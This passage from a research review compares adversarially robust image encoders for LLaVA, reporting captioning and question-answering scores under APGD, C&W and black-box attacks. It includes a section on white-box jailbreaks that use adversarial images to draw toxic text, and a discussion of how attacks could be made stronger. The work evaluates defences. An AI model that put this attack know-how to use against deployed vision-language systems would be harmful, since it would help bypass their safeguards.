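| Δ²LLaVA (4/255) | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA (8/255) | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

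Most of the improvement comes from the encoder, which reduces clean performance only slightly. With 336-pixel images, ΔLLaVA scores 75.9% on VQAv2 and 45.1% on TextVQA, against 76.6% and 46.1% for standard LLaVA. Its drop on TextVQA is much smaller than Robust-LLaVA-G's 45%. However, ΔCLIP uses the larger ViT-H architecture, so these results do not show how well an encoder of CLIP's size could perform.

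Adversarial instruction tuning helps most against large perturbations. The 8/255 version gained 11.3 points on VQAv2 against perturbations of that size, but lost 11.5 CIDEr points on clean COCO images. It also did best against targeted attacks at 16/255, where the attacker's string appeared in 3.3% of trials, compared with 65.0% for FARE-4 and 26.7% for TeCoA-4. These rates come from only 60 trials per model.

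When Wang and colleagues tried the same tuning on a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, they got "a completely crashed model". They reported no scores for this run, but the 2026 study did.

### A robust encoder of CLIP's size

In June 2026, three of Robust-LLaVA's authors published a broader set of tests. Malik and colleagues added AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder that has the same ViT-L/14 architecture as LLaVA's CLIP encoder and was adversarially trained only on web images and captions. They also retrained FARE-4 and Sim-CLIP-4 at 336 pixels, because the original versions had been fine-tuned at 224.

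The table shows their averages under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, twice the perturbation budget of the main 2025 comparison. The captioning average covers COCO and Flickr30k, and the question-answering average covers the other four datasets.

| Encoder | Captioning clean | Captioning attacked | Questions clean | Questions attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 0 |
| FARE-4 | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54 | 14.19 |
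| Sim-CLIP-4 | 85.63 | 11.18 | 46.37 | 13.12 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.33 | 7.26 | 36.60 | 10.12 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.89 | 32.93 | 44.58 | 21.28 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.71 | 34.39 | 45.81 | 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86 | 25.92 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is more robust than AdvXL-G with less than a third of the parameters. On clean images, it scores 120.31 on COCO, almost the same as CLIP's 121.30, and 38.98 on TextVQA, compared with 22.64 for AdvXL-G and 42.86 for CLIP. Much of Robust-LLaVA's loss in clean performance was therefore avoidable without giving up robustness.

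This study removes two of the differences that confounded the 2025 comparison: encoder size and, for FARE-4, image resolution. It is unclear whether resolution is also matched for Sim-CLIP-4, because its scores on all six datasets are identical to those in the 2025 paper to two decimal places. Either the 2025 experiments already used a 336-pixel version or the new table repeats the old results.

The models still differ in their training data and, it seems, in whether the rest of LLaVA was retrained. Malik and colleagues introduce the table as a comparison "under standard two-stage LLaVA training", but elsewhere they call FARE-4 and Sim-CLIP-4 plug-and-play baselines. In the repository for the 2025 paper, they describe both as plugged in "without further training". A clear test of FARE-4 with a retrained connecting layer and language model is still missing.

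The closest result comes from a LLaVA that Malik and colleagues trained on the features of two encoders at once, AdvXL-G and FARE-4. At 4/255 it scored 38.05 on COCO, barely above the 35.14 of plug-in FARE-4. This suggests that training LLaVA on FARE's features adds little robustness, but the evidence is indirect because the language model also learned from AdvXL-G's features.

### The origin of AdvXLCLIP-L

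Malik and colleagues describe AdvXLCLIP-L and a larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, as AdvXL encoders without the final ImageNet stage. They credit both to the AdvXL paper by Wang and colleagues, not to Double Visual Defense. But some details fit ΔCLIP better. AdvXL's two large models are a ViT-H and a ViT-G, whereas ΔCLIP comes as a ViT-H and a ViT-L/14. Wang, Xie and colleagues released the ViT-L/14 on the model page *delta_clip_l14_224*. AdvXL's web-scale stage also used 84-pixel images, and an encoder could hardly learn to read text as well as AdvXLCLIP-L does from images that small.

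This evidence is circumstantial, and Malik and colleagues do not link the two encoders. If AdvXLCLIP-L is AdvXL stopped early, its lead over AdvXL-G in their results suggests that ImageNet fine-tuning does harm. If it is ΔCLIP, the lead could also come from the better captions, the caption-writing loss or the larger training images.

### Image-text training or scale

Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial training on images with text is "the critical factor", and that "uni-modal scale alone" is insufficient. Their evidence for the second claim is that the ViT-B/16 does worse than FARE-4 under attack. But this encoder is the smallest in the comparison and was trained only on ImageNet's about 1.3 million images, so its failure shows only that a small encoder trained on little data is insufficient.

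To separate the two factors, researchers would need an encoder of the same size, adversarially trained on the same web images without captions, for example by learning to produce similar features for altered copies of an image. None of these studies included such an encoder. AdvXL-H, AdvXL-G and AdvXLCLIP-L all learned from image-text pairs, so comparing them cannot show what the text contributed.

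The alignment test adds little evidence here. It measures how well an encoder's features map onto CLIP's, which favours encoders that learned to match captions. Malik and colleagues say the test predicts which encoders will work in LLaVA, but only three of the robust encoders they tested were later used in LLaVA, and they did not run the alignment test on AdvXLCLIP-L. Image-text training may well be the important factor, since LLaVA's language model needs features that relate to words. The experiments are consistent with this but do not establish it.

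### Adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA

Malik and colleagues also applied adversarial instruction tuning to the LLaVA model with AdvXLCLIP-L, using three steps of PGD at 4/255. They kept the encoder frozen and updated only the connecting layer and the language model. To save compute, they trained the language model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights.

Under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, tuning raised the average captioning score from 41.6 to 43.5 and question answering from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, captioning fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and question answering from 51.9% to 49.4%. Malik and colleagues call these losses minimal, but the captioning loss is about twice the gain under attack. On a mix of clean and adversarial images, tuning would raise the average captioning score only if more than about two-thirds of the images were adversarial. For question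 answering, the threshold is a little over one-third.

The question-answering gain is also statistically more convincing, since it covers 2,000 attacked questions and appears on all four datasets. The 1.9-point CIDEr gain comes from one reported run and could partly be chance. Under the weaker single APGD attack at 4/255, tuning made practically no difference to either average. Tuning helped only against strong attacks, where help is most useful, and it helped much less than replacing the encoder.

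With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the same procedure lowered clean captioning from 100.3 to 54.8 and clean question answering from 54.5% to 36.5%, while scores under APGD-Ensemble stayed at or near zero. A likely reason is that an attacker can move CLIP's features almost anywhere without exceeding the perturbation budget. The language model would then train on features that carry little information about the image and learn to rely on them less, which would hurt it on clean images too. Wang and colleagues had reported a similar collapse 17 months earlier.

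Malik and colleagues tested several variations:

- Adversarial training in stage 1 as well as stage 2 lowered attacked captioning slightly, to 42.0, and left question answering almost unchanged at 30.7%.
- One attack step instead of three gave 42.1 for captioning and 27.3% for question answering. Five steps gave 42.7 and 29.8%, no better than three.
- Updating the encoder during stage 2 lowered attacked captioning from 43.5 to 35.1, although clean scores rose slightly.

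The last result seems to conflict with Double Visual Defense, where Wang and colleagues updated the encoder during tuning and still gained robustness. They set its learning rate to one twentieth of the rate for the rest of the model, which may have protected the encoder's features. They did not compare this with a frozen encoder, so freezing might have worked better for them too.

### Jailbreaks with the new encoder

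In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Malik and colleagues tested AdvXLCLIP-L against a white-box jailbreak attack. They paired adversarial images with about 1,200 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text and counted the responses that an automatic classifier scored above 0.5 for any kind of toxicity.

| Model | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE-4 | 274 | 299 | 626 |
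| Sim-CLIP-4 | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

AdvXLCLIP-L produces roughly half as many toxic responses as CLIP. Its lead over Sim-CLIP-4 is under two percentage points at 16/255, which is too small to mean much, but is clear at 128/255, where FARE-4 does worse than CLIP. Adversarial tuning removes only another 10 to 21 toxic responses.

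The table gives no counts for unaltered images, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 200 or more toxic responses are related to the attack. CLIP also produced fewer toxic responses at 64/255 than at 16/255. Every change allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255, so a fully optimised attack should do at least as well at 64/255. The attack evidently missed some of the best adversarial images, and the counts may understate what a better attacker could achieve.

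### Newer fine-tuned encoders

Other researchers continued to fine-tune CLIP. AdPO (2025) trains the encoder so that the multimodal model prefers correct outputs on clean images and rejects the misleading outputs that adversarial images cause. In Malik and colleagues' tests on COCO and VQAv2, AdPO beat FARE-4 on clean and attacked images but was similarly weak under APGD-Ensemble. These tests are the only direct comparison between a newer fine-tuning method and AdvXLCLIP-L.

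In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed one objection to TeCoA and FARE by replacing ImageNet with web data. They fine-tuned CLIP on a million image-text pairs, still a tiny fraction of the billions of samples used to train ΔCLIP, and evaluated it only on classification.

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* reports a 4.3-point gain over FARE at 4/255 (22.2% against 17.9%), averaged over 16 classification datasets. ΔCLIP led FARE-4 by about 31 points on a similar set. The difference between the two gains is large, but the comparison is rough because the attacks differed and the encoders were of very different sizes. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes another plug-in encoder, guided by both the original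 CLIP features and captions, and reports better robustness than earlier methods in captioning and question answering.

So far, none of these methods has come close to a web-scale robust encoder in a published comparison.

### Were the attacks adaptive?

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. A good gradient attack on an adversarially trained network is already close to adaptive. The robust LLaVA models have no random component, input filter or other step that blocks gradients, and the attacks use gradients through the whole model.

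The main danger is gradient masking, in which adversarial images exist but the model's gradients do not lead the attacker to them. One symptom is that images made against another model do more damage than a direct attack. Malik and colleagues' transfer tests can serve as a check for masking, although the paper did not present them as one, and the results fit the pattern expected without it. At 8/255, a direct attack lowered AdvXL-G's COCO score to 46.57, while images made against other models lowered it only to 95.12 (AdvXL-H), 104.55 (FARE-4) and 109.75 (CLIP).

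They also attacked the adversarially tuned model with the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which uses a different loss from APGD, and with a variant that produces smoother changes. The model's average performance was similar under all three attacks. In a separate black-box test at 16/255, they made adversarial images against a group of other vision models. LLaVA's accuracy at recognising the main object was 10 to 12 points higher with AdvXLCLIP-L or AdvXLCLIP-H than with the nearest robust baseline, though the test used only 100 images.

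This is reasonable evidence that the robustness is real, but the tests were not a determined attempt to break the models. Malik and colleagues did not design an attack around the weaknesses of these particular encoders. They also did not raise the perturbation budget until the captioning and question-answering scores reached zero, which is a simple test of whether an attack works. At 8/255, switching from a single APGD attack to APGD-Ensemble cut AdvXLCLIP-L's COCO score from 80.96 to 53.14, and a stronger attack might lower it further. The reported scores are therefore best read as upper limits on robustness.

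No independent team appears to have tried to break these models either. ΔCLIP's developers evaluated it themselves, and the researchers who evaluated AdvXLCLIP-L present LLaVA with that encoder as their own method.

### Added noise and prompt wording

Malik and colleagues also looked for low-compute defences for a LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. Adding random noise to each input image raised scores under attack from near zero to levels comparable with the robust models, with little loss on clean images. The noise partly undoes the attack. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between the features of an adversarial image and its clean original rose from 0.53 to 0.71. For the adversarially tuned model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could raise it only slightly.

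They call this a black-box defence, although the attacker has the model's weights and lacks only knowledge of the noise. The defence also helped against an attacker who expects noise and optimises the image over many noisy copies at once (expectation over transformation), but they acknowledge that the improvement does "not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries". Noise may stop an attacker who has prepared images for a standard LLaVA, but these results don't show that it can replace a robust encoder.

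Malik and colleagues also tried changing the prompt, which had less effect. They told the model that the image might be, or was, adversarially perturbed, or they placed a random string or sentence before the request. Earlier researchers had reported gains from such changes under a single APGD attack. Under APGD-Ensemble, the changes helped only marginally with ordinary CLIP and somewhat more with robust encoders. An attacker who knows the new prompt can include it when optimising the image.

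### Limits of the tested models

Nearly all of these results come from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023. Malik and colleagues also tested AdvXLCLIP-L in OpenFlamingo-7B, where it beat CLIP and FARE-4 on every task. They report only the average of clean and attacked scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain is in robustness.

Both models were built around a frozen CLIP encoder, so it is unusually easy to replace. The problem is harder for a developer who trains the encoder together with the language model, because updating the encoder reduced robustness in the 2026 experiments even when the training images were adversarial. Neither study tested whether a robust encoder keeps its advantage through much longer multimodal training or in a much larger model.

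The robustness is also specific to small pixel changes. In the 2026 tests of ordinary image damage, going from the mildest to the most severe fog cut the COCO score by 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and by 14% with CLIP. For reduced contrast, the drops were 95% and 31%. AdvXLCLIP-L held up better than CLIP against JPEG compression and slightly better against random noise. Both are more like the changes it trained on than fog is.
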